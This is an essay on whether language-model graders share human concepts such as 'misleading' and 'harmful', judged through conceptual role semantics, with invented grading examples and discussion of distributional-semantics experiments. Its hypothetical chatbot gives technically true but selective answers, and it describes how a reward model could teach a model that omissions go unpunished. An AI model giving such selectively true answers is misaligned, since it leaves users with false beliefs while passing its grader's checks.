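# Do language models share human concepts? Judging by patterns of use

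## What is a shared concept, and why judge it by use?

Conceptual role semantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of language and mind according to which the meaning of a word, or the content of a concept, depends wholly or partly on how a thinker uses it: what leads her to apply it, what she concludes from it and what she takes it to rule out. Philosophers developed these theories for human thought, but they also bear on language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers train these models on people's ratings of their answers and now leave much of the rating to other models. People and models both use words such as "harmful", "helpful" and "misleading" in this work, but they may not be using the same concepts. Conceptual role semantics suggests checking this by comparing how they use the words, rather than relying on the shared words themselves.

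In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot whether a certain sleeping pill is safe for her father, who is 78. The chatbot answers in three true sentences: the regulator approved the pill in 2019, people who took it in a trial of 2,000 adults fell asleep twenty minutes sooner, and no participant under 60 had a serious fall. The answer leaves out that one in twelve of the trial's participants over 70 had serious falls. A human grader rates the answer "misleading". A model grader, which is a language model with the same rating job (developers often call it an LLM judge), rates it "not misleading".

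The two graders agree on ordinary cases. If an answer states that nobody in the trial had any side effects, both choose "misleading", and most answers in a batch are about that easy. Suppose 4 answers in 100 are selective truths like the one about the pill, and the graders agree on the other 96. Comparing their labels then shows 96 per cent agreement, and the difference between them becomes clear only from how they use the label. From "misleading", the human grader concludes that a reader will probably come away believing something false, and that the writer should have mentioned the falls. She keeps her verdict when told that every sentence is true, whereas the model grader then outputs "not misleading" every time. The model seems to be labelling false answers, which overlap with misleading ones often enough that nobody notices.

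### Word, concept, reference, conception

Both graders use the word "misleading", which is a label when they output it as a rating. A concept is what a thinker uses to think about a kind, a property or a thing. Words express concepts, but they don't match one to one. A German grader can express the same concept with a different word, and the English word "bank" expresses two concepts. The reference of a word or concept is whatever it picks out in the world. The human grader's concept picks out answers that tend to leave readers with false beliefs, including the pill answer. If the model grader's label picks out answers that contain a false statement, its reference is different, no matter how many answers the two have in common.

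Two concepts can refer to the same thing and still be different concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of table salt and sodium chloride, which are the same substance. Someone who knows both expressions but has never learned this can rationally accept that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does. Her two concepts differ in what philosophers call cognitive significance. They would have the same cognitive significance only if it were obvious to her that both referred to the same thing.

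A person's conception is the beliefs and examples they attach to a concept. A pharmacist knows a dozen ways to make a drug trial look better than it was, and her customer may know one. Their conceptions of misleading medical advice differ greatly, yet they can talk about it, disagree about whether a leaflet is misleading, and settle the disagreement. People could hardly communicate if they needed identical conceptions, since no two people believe all the same things about anything.

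So the model grader's miss has two possible explanations. The grader may have the human concept but a thin conception of how answers mislead. In that case, pointing out the missing falls should change its label, as it would change a distracted person's verdict. Or the grader may use "misleading" to mean only "contains a false statement". In that case, pointing out the omission should not change the label, because the answer still contains no false statement. One wrong label is consistent with both explanations, so to tell them apart we also need to know what the grader accepts as a reason for the label, what makes it withdraw the label, and what it concludes from the label.

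Mismatches of this kind have also occurred in real systems. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that had learned to label pictures "wolf" based on the snow in the background. It also attributes a fatal collision between a self-driving Uber and a pedestrian to the system's lack of a concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. Similar mismatches can occur between people. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist share the word "motion", but the Aristotelian uses it to explain changes of quality and the Newtonian uses it to explain the paths of projectiles.

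### Meaning as role

Judging by use is close to what people already do. They count a foreign word as a translation of an English one if it has the same role, and they credit someone with understanding a word if she uses it correctly and responds sensibly when others use it. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Robert Brandom uses the example of a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things to show that applying a label correctly is not enough for having a concept. The parrot may sort colours as reliably as a person, but Brandom concludes that it has no concept of red because it does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as a reason to accept "That's coloured".

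In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) states the general view that a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's cognitive life, in perception, thought and decision-making. He excludes effects unrelated to content, such as any boost that happy thoughts may give the immune system, but includes effects that a thought would have had in other circumstances. This matters for testing. The role of a grader's concept covers what she would do with a selective truth, even if she has never come across one.

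The cleanest example is "and". Two rules give its whole role:

- Introduction: from P and Q taken separately, infer "P and Q".
- Elimination: from "P and Q", infer P, and likewise infer Q.

Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, restates the rules as a description of a mind. Suppose a thinker has some way C of combining two thoughts into a third. C is her concept of conjunction, whatever it looks or sounds like, if she is strongly disposed to accept C(P, Q) when she accepts P and Q and considers whether C(P, Q), and strongly disposed to accept each part when she accepts C(P, Q). "Or" fails this test because P does not follow from "P or Q". Scott Soames objected that someone who accepts every sufficiently probable claim might accept P and accept Q but not their conjunction, since a conjunction can be less probable than either part. Harman replies that belief does not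 work by such a rule.

Most words have nothing so tidy. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, asks whether two people have the same concept if only one of them is prepared to infer "dangerous" from "tiger". A difference over inferring "animal" seems more serious, but it is hard to give a rule that explains why. Keeping only the inferences that sound like definitions does not help much. "Cat" and "dog" both lead to "animal", and if "is probably capable of purring" is excluded as a mere fact about cats, little remains to distinguish them. "Misleading" is at least as untidy as "tiger", since people differ over whether it implies an intention to deceive and whether a careless reader's mistake counts. Block guessed that a scientific account of meaning would replace "same or different" with degrees of similarity along several dimensions.

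### Whose role, and how far does it reach?

Supporters of conceptual role semantics disagree about what belongs in a concept's role, and this affects what we would have to compare across graders.

Much of the tradition comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), he holds that when we report what someone said, we classify the utterance by its function, much as calling a piece a pawn classifies it by what it does in chess. He argues that any language needs three kinds of pattern. Speakers respond to things around them with words, as when someone sees a red table and says so. They infer one sentence from another, as from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". And they move from words to action, as when someone thinks "I will now raise my hand" and then raises it. Children learn these patterns because the adults who train them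 reinforce what fits and discourage what does not, and children conform to the rules well before they can state any. Sellars considers the patterns of avoidance, such as not contradicting oneself, the most important. It would be absurd, for example, to report that Tom said it was not raining if Tom were also disposed to think aloud, in earnest, that it was raining and not raining.

Harman takes the use of symbols in thinking, such as adding a column of figures, to be more basic than their use in communication, such as telling someone the total. His roles also extend to things in the world, including past and future things. The concept of green, for example, involves seeing green objects, taking greenness as a sign that some fruits are unripe, and refusing to call a spot both green and red at the same time. Block prefers roles that "stop at the skin" and adds a second factor, reference, to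 connect them with the world. He calls his own roles "short-arm" and Harman's "long-arm". The word "I" shows the appeal of separating role from reference. When two people each say "I am ill", they follow the same rule, that "I" refers to the speaker, but they refer to different people. A tester who adopts short-arm roles can compare what two graders infer, but she still has to check reference separately. If she adopts long-arm roles, her comparison already has to include the connection to the world.

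Short-arm roles are also the easiest kind to attribute to a machine that works only with text. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have argued that language models have conceptual roles.

On Brandom's (2018) version, understanding an utterance means knowing what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to that commitment, and what is incompatible with it. *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges* (Brandom, 2007) defines two claims as incompatible if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. The human grader who calls the pill answer "misleading" commits herself to the claim that a typical reader would be misinformed. She is entitled to that claim because the answer leaves out the falls, and she cannot also say that the answer gives a fair picture of the risk. These inferences don't depend on formal logic. In an example Brandom takes from Sellars, the inference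 from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon" is good because of what lightning and thunder are. Brandom also thinks that, outside logic and perhaps parts of mathematics, inferences between sentences don't fully account for meaning. Someone who had mastered every inference from and to "red" but could not apply the word to red things on sight would be missing part of its meaning.

These differences reflect a disagreement over whether a concept's role consists of the inferences people are disposed to make, as Block holds, or those they ought to make, as Brandom holds. If the human grader accepts the pill answer because she is tired after a long shift, then on Brandom's view she has broken a standard that still binds her. A theory based on dispositions has to explain why her lapse is an error and not simply part of her concept. Block admits that supporters have no agreed way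 to do this, and calls the view "more of a framework for a theory than an actual theory". Brandom's view has difficulty with the language model grader, because it is disputed whether a language model can hold commitments at all.

### Where the ratings go

A language model is first trained for a narrower task than grading. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe this task as next-token prediction, in which the model predicts the token most likely to follow a given text. A token is a word or a piece of one (GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics"). The training text includes books, websites and academic articles, so it contains many examples of people calling things misleading and arguing about it. Human ratings are usually added afterwards. In a common method, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better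 one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). They then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores. To evaluate the finished model, human graders rate a sample of its answers using a rubric, which sets out written criteria and rating levels. Because this is slow and expensive, models do much of the grading, and developers commonly check them by counting how often their labels match the human ones.

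All of this depends on labels and choices. If few of the rated answers are true but misleading because of what they omit, a reward model that penalises falsehood fits the data about as well as one that penalises misleading people. A language model trained with the first reward model could then learn that leaving things out carries no penalty.

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue from problems like this one that an AI system learning what people value must infer it from their actions. Those actions depend on how people represent their situation. If someone who does not know about bike lanes stands in one, an observer who assumes that she does know might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

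Their formal setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches a path ζ through some environment and infers the reward function R that the person was pursuing. The standard method computes P(R | ζ), on the assumption that the person plans with the true dynamics T of the environment, that is, with the facts about which action leads where. Rane and colleagues let her plan with a simplified version T̃ and have the observer infer both at once, P(R, T̃ | ζ). They then bound how much an observer can lose on the true task by ignoring T̃:

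gap ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, |R|max is the largest reward, and the last term measures how much the person's picture differs from the facts. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the bound allows even a small difference to do a lot of damage when a planner looks far ahead.

A bound does not show whether the damage ever happens, so they simulated it. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through unlocked buildings, and she thinks they are all locked, so she goes for fast food. In grid mazes based on this story, the demonstrator who didn't know about the shortcuts reached her preferred goal in only one of three runs. The standard method inferred with high confidence that she preferred the other goal, while the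 joint method inferred her preference correctly. When 100 people watched replays of the same paths and judged both what the walker wanted and whether she knew about the shortcuts, their answers were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

Alice has the concepts of a building, a door and a lock, but lacks a belief about which doors are open, so "concept" is not quite the right word for what she is missing. The experiment supports the slightly different claim that nobody can infer a person's values from their behaviour without knowing how that person sees the situation. This is still a problem for grading, where the behaviour is a label. "Prerequisite" may also be too strong. Whether an omission makes an answer misleading depends partly on what writers owe their readers, which is a question of value, so people probably settle the concept and the value together for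 words like "misleading". The practical worry remains despite both objections. A developer could train a model never to give misleading answers, and the model could meet that standard perfectly as its own grader applies the word, yet still give the woman asking about her father the three true sentences about the pill.

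## Which inferences must two users of a word have in common?

If a tester listed everything that leads two graders to call something "harmful" and everything they infer from the word, the graders' lists would differ. One grader used to be a nurse and infers that advice is harmful if it tells people to stop taking their steroids overnight, while the other has never heard that this is risky. The tester has to decide whether such differences give the graders different concepts or only different beliefs about the same thing.

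One answer is that they must have every inference in common. But the inferences people draw depend on what they believe. Only someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow". No two people have all the same beliefs, so no two people would have the same concept. This is an extreme form of holism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines as the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, the philosophers Fodor and Lepore list what would follow: nobody could translate a sentence, contradict another person, or mean today what she meant yesterday. Block (1998), in *Holism*, points out that even changing one's mind becomes hard to understand. If a grader's concept of harm shifts with her beliefs, the claim she rejects on Tuesday is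 not the claim she accepted on Monday. Philosophers call this the instability objection.

Or the tester could count only the inferences that hold because of what the word means. "Cow" to "animal" seems to be one of these, and "brown cow" to "dangerous" does not. Philosophers call truths of meaning analytic and truths of fact synthetic, and W. V. Quine argued that no principled line separates them, not merely that the line is blurry. Fodor and Lepore show that relying on the distinction here would be circular. Analytic inferences are guaranteed by the meanings of the words, and conceptual role semantics was supposed to explain what those meanings are, so it cannot use them to choose the inferences that make them up. A dictionary won't help the tester either, because its compilers record what people commonly say and infer without separating meaning from fact.

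Fodor and Lepore have another reason not to count every inference as part of a word's meaning. People understand phrases they have never met because they know the words and the grammar, so the meaning of "brown cow" must come from the meanings of "brown" and "cow". But the phrase's full inferential role can't be derived this way. Suppose there are many harmless cows, many harmless brown things, and a few brown cows, nearly all of them dangerous. Then "brown cow" makes "dangerous" likely, though neither "brown" nor "cow" does. Hartry Field had proposed describing inferential roles by degrees of probability, but this doesn't help, because the probabilities for the parts don't fix the probability for the whole. Grammar does license the inference from "brown cow" to "brown", and from "harmful answer" to "answer", but it doesn't determine what follows from "harmful" alone.

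They conclude that we must either restore the analytic/synthetic distinction or stop identifying meaning with role and look for a connection between words and the world, such as dogs causing people to say "dog". They admit that "nobody can draw the line, so every inference counts" is a slippery-slope argument, and that such arguments often lead from true premises to false conclusions. Supporters of conceptual role semantics have looked for ways to avoid counting every inference.

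### A core that everyone must accept

Christopher Peacocke and Paul Boghossian have defended the view that a few inferences fix a concept and that the rest reflect what a person believes. The two rules for "and" look like inferences of this kind. For "if", the usual candidate is modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "If A then B" and "A" to "B". *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* sets out the strict form of the view, in which assent is both necessary and sufficient for understanding, so that a thinker grasps the concept of a vixen if and only if she accepts that vixens are female foxes.

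If this were right, testing would be easy. We would find the core inferences for "harmful", ask each grader whether it accepted them, and fail any grader that rejected one.

Timothy Williamson argues that people can understand any sentence without accepting it, even one that seems as obviously true as "Every vixen is a vixen." *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a course handout on his book *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, describes two people who don't accept that sentence. Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there are some Fs. He also believes a conspiracy theory that foxes don't exist, so he considers the sentence false. Stephen has a theory of vagueness on which some instances of the generalisation are neither true nor false, so he concludes that the generalisation isn't true. We can suppose that both men have published articles on the logic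 of "every" and insist that they use the word in its ordinary English sense. Their opinions are odd, but it would be strange to say that they don't understand "every".

Vann McGee, a distinguished logician, published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens, one of them about the 1980 American presidential election. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. They also had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was in second place. Most logicians think that McGee is wrong about modus ponens, but none of them could seriously claim that he doesn't understand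 the word "if".

A defender of the core can fall back on the weaker claim that understanding requires a disposition to assent, not actual assent. Perhaps McGee is still inclined to accept modus ponens and overrides that inclination on theoretical grounds, much as someone who has measured the lines in a visual illusion still sees one as longer. Williamson answers that we can imagine experts whom nothing would induce to change their minds. The defender might then locate the disposition in mental processing that the expert doesn't notice. That relies on a guess about how human reasoning works, and even a correct guess would describe only human beings, not what understanding requires of anyone. Warren, himself an inferentialist, has defended links between understanding and assent, and he rejects Williamson's charge that accepting them is dogmatic.

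Williamson's cases do seem to rule out the easy test. A careful grader might deny that an answer can be misleading if nobody meant to deceive, and other graders would argue with her, as logicians argue with McGee, rather than conclude that she didn't understand the word. But Peter rejects only one sentence about "every" and goes along with almost everything else that people do with the word. If he also refused to conclude from "Every seat is taken" that the seat by the window is taken, and kept refusing similar inferences, we would start to doubt that he meant *every*. A person may need to accept many of the usual inferences to share a word's meaning, even if no particular one is required.

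### Similar enough

That leads back to Block's idea of replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. Its best-known defender is Paul Churchland. In *Neurosemantics* (2007), he treats concepts as points, regions or paths in a space of possible patterns of neural activity. His simplified example is a three-dimensional space for recognising faces. Each dimension stands for a feature, such as the width of the nose, and faces that look alike lie close together. Churchland guesses that people use at least twenty dimensions.

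Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object that this only moves the old problem. Everything is similar to everything else in some respect, so a claim of similarity means little until someone specifies the respect. In the face space, the choice of dimensions specifies it. If we replace nose width with the weight of the face's owner, different faces become neighbours. People may also give the same dimensions different weights. You and I might agree that being well read matters in judging philosophers and engineers, but I might think it matters much more for philosophers and you much more for engineers. Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to measure how much our concepts then differ. It is also unclear what to do when one person has a dimension that the other lacks. Suppose you think of Nebraska as about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of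 Guadalajara. Deciding whether that matters to the concept of Nebraska looks very much like deciding which inferences count.

They also doubt that a measure of similarity would be much use if we had one. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. This objection matters a good deal for grading, because "misleading" and "contains a false statement" are also similar, yet only one of them applies to the answer about the sleeping pill. The woman asking about her father could not tell from a high similarity score which of the two concepts her chatbot was using.

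Churchland replied to the problem about dimensions by citing Laakso and Cottrell, who had found a way to compare neural networks with different numbers of neurons and different inputs. They compared distances inside one network with distances inside the other. Two maps drawn on different grids can agree in the same way, if towns that are far apart on one are also far apart on the other.

Fodor and Lepore respond that Churchland has confused two kinds of space. A dimension of a neural space is how active some neuron is, whereas a dimension of a semantic space is a property that the thinker attributes to things. Two people's brains can therefore be in similar states without this showing that the people are thinking similar thoughts. In a further example, my concept of a rock has a place on just three scales, hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light, and yours has the same place on all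 three. You also have a scale for how animate things are, and you think rocks are livelier than turtles. Our concepts match on every scale we share but are obviously not alike.

They are right that Churchland needs an argument to get from similar activity to similar meaning. The rock example works best against a comparison that uses only three scales. It is less damaging to the comparison of distances, because someone who thinks rocks are livelier than turtles will place rocks nearer to animals than I do, and her distances between "rock", "turtle" and "gravel" will differ from mine.

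### How far do meanings move?

Whether holism makes meanings too unstable to share depends partly on how far they shift in practice. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, tested this by building small holistic systems and altering them. They used distributional models, which represent a word by the words that occur near it. The simplest type, a count model, gives each word a list of numbers for how often it occurs near every other word. In a made-up example, "dog" occurs near "paws" 50 times and near "bark" 77 times, while "cat" occurs near "paws" 48 times and near "bark" 4 times. These numbers are coordinates, so words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. Large language models build on the same idea, but they also adjust a word's numbers to the passage around it.

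Adding a page of text to a model like this changes a huge number of coordinates, as critics of holism would expect. Grindrod and colleagues distinguish absolute instability, which is change in a word's position, from differential instability, which is change in its distances from other words. Rotating the whole space about its centre, for example, changes the coordinates but none of the distances. They argue that only differential instability bears on communication, because on this approach a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words.

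Their first model used *The Making of Americans*, a novel by Gertrude Stein of about 522,000 words with a vocabulary of only 5,317. For each word, they counted the words that appeared within ten places on either side. They then ranked other words by their cosine similarity to it, which reaches 1 when two words occur near other words in exactly the same proportions. Next they added "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", a café story by Ernest Hemingway of just under 1,500 words, and repeated the count.

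They also ran a larger experiment with word2vec, a program that learns a word's coordinates by training a small neural network to predict missing words from the words around them. They trained one model on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, about 143 million words, and another on the same articles plus an entire encyclopedia of philosophy, which added 21 million words, or about 15 per cent.

| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Nearest neighbours afterwards |
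|---|---|---|---|
| "know" (Stein, then Hemingway) | 1,405 | 3 | The same nine, in the same order |
| "glass" (Stein, then Hemingway) | 2 | 5 | All nine replaced |
| "can" (Wikipedia, then philosophy) | Very common | Very common | The same ten, with the last two swapped |
| "atomism" (Wikipedia, then philosophy) | 9 | 662 | Seven of ten kept |

"Know" shows the difference between the two kinds of instability. All its scores moved slightly (its similarity to "understand" went from 0.9523 to 0.9528), but its neighbours stayed the same. The neighbours of "glass" went from words like "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" in Stein's novel to "saucer", "waiter" and "table" once Hemingway's writing, with its drinkers, was added. We would want a model to reflect this change, since the word had gone from hardly ever meaning a thing to drink from to usually meaning one. The change in "glass" had very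 little effect on "know". Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word's stability is roughly proportional to how often and how consistently people use it, and that common words then stabilise rarer ones. "Atomism" fits this: it appeared more than seventy times as often in the added text as in the original, and most of its neighbours stayed the same.

These results answer part of Fodor and Lepore's challenge. Two words are now similar in a definite respect, which is that they occur in similar contexts. Nobody has to decide which properties are basic, because the dimensions of a count model are other words rather than features like nose width. And "Nebraska" can still be close in meaning to "Kansas" and "Iowa" for a person who has never heard of Guadalajara.

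However, this comparison favors holism more than a comparison of two real speakers would. In both experiments, the second model learned from everything the first one had, plus a little more. That resembles one reader before and after a new book, whereas two graders have heard and read different things all their lives. Grindrod and colleagues reply that two speakers can rely on the words and connections they share, an idea they take from the philosopher Mary Hesse, but they did not build models of two such speakers. Word2vec also starts from random settings, so some of the movement around "atomism" may come from those settings rather than from the philosophy.

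A more serious problem for a theory of conceptual roles is that words used in similar contexts need not support the same inferences. The second-nearest neighbour of "know" in Stein's novel is "it". In the Wikipedia model, "can" and "must" have a similarity score of 0.89, but "You can leave" does not imply "You must leave", and a grader who confused the two words would misapply a rubric.

A further question is how similar two users' inferences must be. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication may succeed by degrees, with people speaking of failure only when they notice one. For example, you ask whether I like peas, I say yes, and you serve marrowfat peas, which I don't much like. Until dinner, neither of us knew that we understood "peas" differently. They also suggest looking for a threshold, if there is one, by observing when people complain that communication has broken down. This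 works when people discover the misunderstanding, as we did at dinner, but it works less well when a chatbot's user has formed a false belief, because she doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

### Keeping track of what others mean

Brandom would say that people can communicate even if they would draw different inferences from the same sentence, as long as they keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements. He would therefore say that the search for a common content, whether identical or similar, rests on a mistaken view of communication.

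Suppose a grader knows her colleague believes that only deliberate deception is misleading. When he reports that a leaflet is "not misleading", she takes him to be committed to the claim that nobody set out to fool readers, not to the claim that readers will come away with the right idea. She can then ask him separately whether readers will be fooled, and his answer is as useful to her as if he shared her use of the word. People make the same adjustment all the time with relatives who say "I'm nearly there" before they have left home.

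According to Grindrod and colleagues, Fodor and Lepore reply that accounts like Brandom's still depend on similarity of meaning but don't explain it clearly. One reason to think so is that the grader has to put her colleague's commitments into words to keep track of them, such as "nobody set out to fool the readers", and she must mean by those words roughly what he would. If she misunderstood "fool" as well, her record of him would be wrong. Brandom could answer that she can check "fool" in the same way, by asking more questions, and that she never has to check everything at once. So his approach still needs common ground, but the words that provide it can change from one occasion to the next. A tester can therefore set one word aside and use the others to find out how each grader was using it.

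### A different concept or a different belief?

The philosopher Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, gives a method for finding out whether a dispute is verbal, meaning that it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. We forbid the word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about. That disagreement has to be part of the original one. As a rough check, if reasonable parties came to agree that the new sentence was true, they should also agree that the original sentence was true, and likewise for false.

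Suppose two graders, Ruth and Omar, read a chatbot's reply to a man who asks how to carry out his plan to consume only water for ten days. The reply gives instructions for taking salts and lists the symptoms that mean he must stop, but it doesn't try to talk him out of the plan. Ruth rates it "harmful" and Omar rates it "not harmful". We then ask them to explain what they disagree about without using "harmful", "damaging" or similar words.

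Ruth might say that replies like this put more people in hospital than a refusal would. Omar might say that they put fewer there, because most people who ask will fast anyway, and advice makes it safer. Suppose either of them would switch labels on learning that the other was right about the hospitals. Then they have different beliefs, and admission figures would help them more than a definition would. We have no reason so far to think that they have different concepts.

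But Ruth and Omar might both accept that 4 in 1,000 people end up in hospital after this reply and 6 in 1,000 after a refusal, and still disagree about whether to call the reply harmful. Chalmers suggests splitting the disputed word in two. Let "harmful₁" mean "helps someone do something that may injure them" and "harmful₂" mean "leaves people worse off than a refusal would". Ruth and Omar both accept that the reply is harmful₁ and that it isn't harmful₂. If they then have nothing left to argue about, their disagreement was about what "harmful" means.

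They may well have something left to disagree about. Ruth might think that a company shouldn't help anyone starve himself, even if refusing sends two more people in every thousand to hospital. Omar might think that it should do whatever keeps the most people out of hospital. That would be a moral disagreement, so their original dispute would be at most partly verbal. If we also banned "should", "wrong" and every other moral word, Ruth and Omar would eventually stop arguing, but only because they had no words left to state their disagreement. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word was "good", people who lost that word would still have their moral disagreements but could no longer state them. Chalmers thinks that such cases are rare in English and arise only with especially basic concepts. "Should" might be basic enough, but "harmful" probably isn't, since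 there are so many ways of describing who gets hurt and how.

They might also disagree about what "harmful" means in the rubric. Chalmers would not count this as a remaining substantive disagreement, because it bears on the original dispute only through the meaning of the word. In many philosophical arguments he would advise people to drop such a question, but graders can't, for the same reason that lawyers can't drop a question about what counts as murder. If a developer trains a chatbot on these ratings, whether most graders mean harmful₁ or harmful₂ will affect what it tells the next man who wants to fast. A fairly easy remedy is to include both questions in the rubric.

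Forbidding the word is also useful when graders agree. Chalmers notes that people can agree in words because they mean different things by them. If the chatbot had recommended fasting to someone who had never considered it, Ruth and Omar would both have said "harmful", Ruth because the advice helped him do something risky and Omar because he would have eaten without it. A tester who examined only disagreements would have missed this difference in what they mean by the word.

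Even a purely verbal dispute does not prove that the parties have different concepts. In one of Chalmers's examples, two people agree that Sue said something false without believing it was false. One says that she didn't lie. The other says that she did, because he thinks any false statement is a lie, but he changes his mind when he reflects on what lying is. Chalmers allows that both may have had the same concept of lying all along, and that one of them was wrong about it. So it matters how Omar responds when he sees the two senses of "harmful" side by side. If he says that he or Ruth has been using the word wrongly, he is treating it as a shared word that one of them has misunderstood. We have a better reason to think that he has a different concept if he says that harmful₂ is simply what he means by the word, whatever anyone else means.

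## How is similarity of use measured?

Ruth and Omar could discuss a single chatbot reply to find out what each of them meant by "harmful". A developer comparing a model grader with hundreds of people over thousands of replies needs something she can measure. Researchers have measured different things: the inferences people accept, their judgments of similarity, and distances between patterns of activity inside a model. Data for the later measures in this list are usually easier to collect, but it is harder to say what a match shows.

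### Inference profiles

The most literal method, which Field proposed in 1977, uses probabilities. P(A | C) is how confident a thinker would be in sentence A, supposing that C is true. As Block reports Field's proposal, two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for that thinker if and only if P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C.

This determines what follows from A and B as well as what supports them. If C is A itself, P(A | A) is 1, so P(B | A) must be 1 too. By the same reasoning, P(A | B) must be 1. She is certain of each sentence if she supposes the other, so she would draw the same conclusions from either one, with equal confidence. For someone who has never learned that table salt is sodium chloride, P("sodium chloride dissolves" | "table salt dissolves") is less than 1, so the two sentences have different roles.

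Nobody could measure a complete role. Harman calculated that thirty pieces of evidence already call for about a billion conditional probabilities, since each piece may be true or false and 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. So a tester has to pick some questions and leave out the rest. Suppose she asks our two graders what follows from calling an answer misleading, and gets these invented numbers:

| If an answer is misleading, how likely is it that it … | Person | Model | Gap |
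|---|---|---|---|
| contains a false statement? | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| leaves the reader with a false belief? | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| was meant to deceive? | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| should lose marks? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| could be true in every sentence? | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The mean gap is 0.23. If she had asked only the middle three questions, it would have been under 0.02, and she would have reported that the graders use the word almost identically. If she had asked only the other two, about false statements and true sentences, it would have been 0.55. Those two questions are closely related, so asking both counts much the same disagreement twice. (Their answers needn't add up to 1, because the last question is about what a misleading answer could be like.) Without the last question, the mean gap falls to 0.14. Adding ten questions on which the graders agree exactly would lower it from 0.23 to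 0.08.

So the average means little until the tester can defend her choice of questions. A developer can probably best defend hers by pointing to how she will use the labels. She is going to train a chatbot on them, so she can't leave out the questions that separate selective truths from falsehoods. She should also publish the whole table, not just the mean.

Field himself doubted that roles defined in this way could be compared between people. Block, citing him, explains part of the difficulty with "cat" and "dog". We might distinguish the two concepts by noting that "is a cat" rules out "is a dog". This works for one person, but to compare two people we would first have to know that your "dog" corresponds to mine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for counting shared inferences, since two people make the same inference only if the concepts in it are the same.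 In the table, the graders nearly agree that a misleading answer leaves the reader with a false belief. If the model uses "false belief" for any belief the answer states falsely, that agreement is very weak evidence of a shared concept.

The tester can reduce the problem, though not remove it, by asking about plainer things, such as whether the woman will now tell her father that the pill is safe. In a comment on an online forum, Kris Brown makes a related objection to using probabilities as a theory of meaning. Probability theory is a formal calculus, so if we swapped "cat" and "dog" throughout, all the calculations would come out the same. The sentences must therefore already have their content when we attach probabilities to them. This seems right as an objection to explaining meaning by probabilities alone. It matters less if the tester only wants a record of how two graders use a word,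 and has other reasons to think they share most of their vocabulary.

A profile also records mistakes. Block gives the example of someone who mistakes coyotes for dogs. We wouldn't want to conclude that her word "dog" means "dog or coyote". A tester can at least ask each question twice, some time apart, and let graders withdraw answers on reflection.

Block points out that a scheme of conditional probabilities can't model how people come up with new hypotheses, since it has to treat the hypotheses as given. A questionnaire has the same limitation, even when the answers are perfectly considered. For example, a model grader might put the chance that an answer is misleading at 0.95 when a tester mentions that the answer omits a serious risk, yet never look for omissions when it grades.

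### Drawing out a role by dialogue

Arguing with people is one way to find inferences that nobody has listed in advance. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a system that does this for a different purpose, to turn an expert's knowledge into a structured record that a computer can reason with. The expert states a position, made up of commitments and denials, and a language model looks for tensions in it. For example, the model might suggest that she can't assert one thing while denying another.

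Allen writes a tension as Γ |~ Δ, meaning that it is incoherent to assert everything in Γ while denying everything in Δ. The notation covers both implications and incompatibilities. "A |~ B" means that anyone who accepts A can't coherently deny B, and "A, B |~", with nothing on the right, means that nobody can coherently assert both A and B. The expert can retract part of her position, refine it, or contest the tension. If she retracts or refines, she has accepted the tension, and the system adds it to a set of implications, I. The system drops any tension she contests.

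Nobody seems to have tried this on graders, but it might work as follows. Both of our graders are asked to suppose that the answer about the sleeping pill is misleading and that every sentence in it is true. The system proposes that these two claims are incompatible. The human grader contests this, but a model grader that uses "misleading" to mean "contains a false statement" accepts it and gives up one of the claims. The result is a record of what each grader accepts under challenge, which makes it closer to Brandom's idea of meaning than a list of probabilities is.

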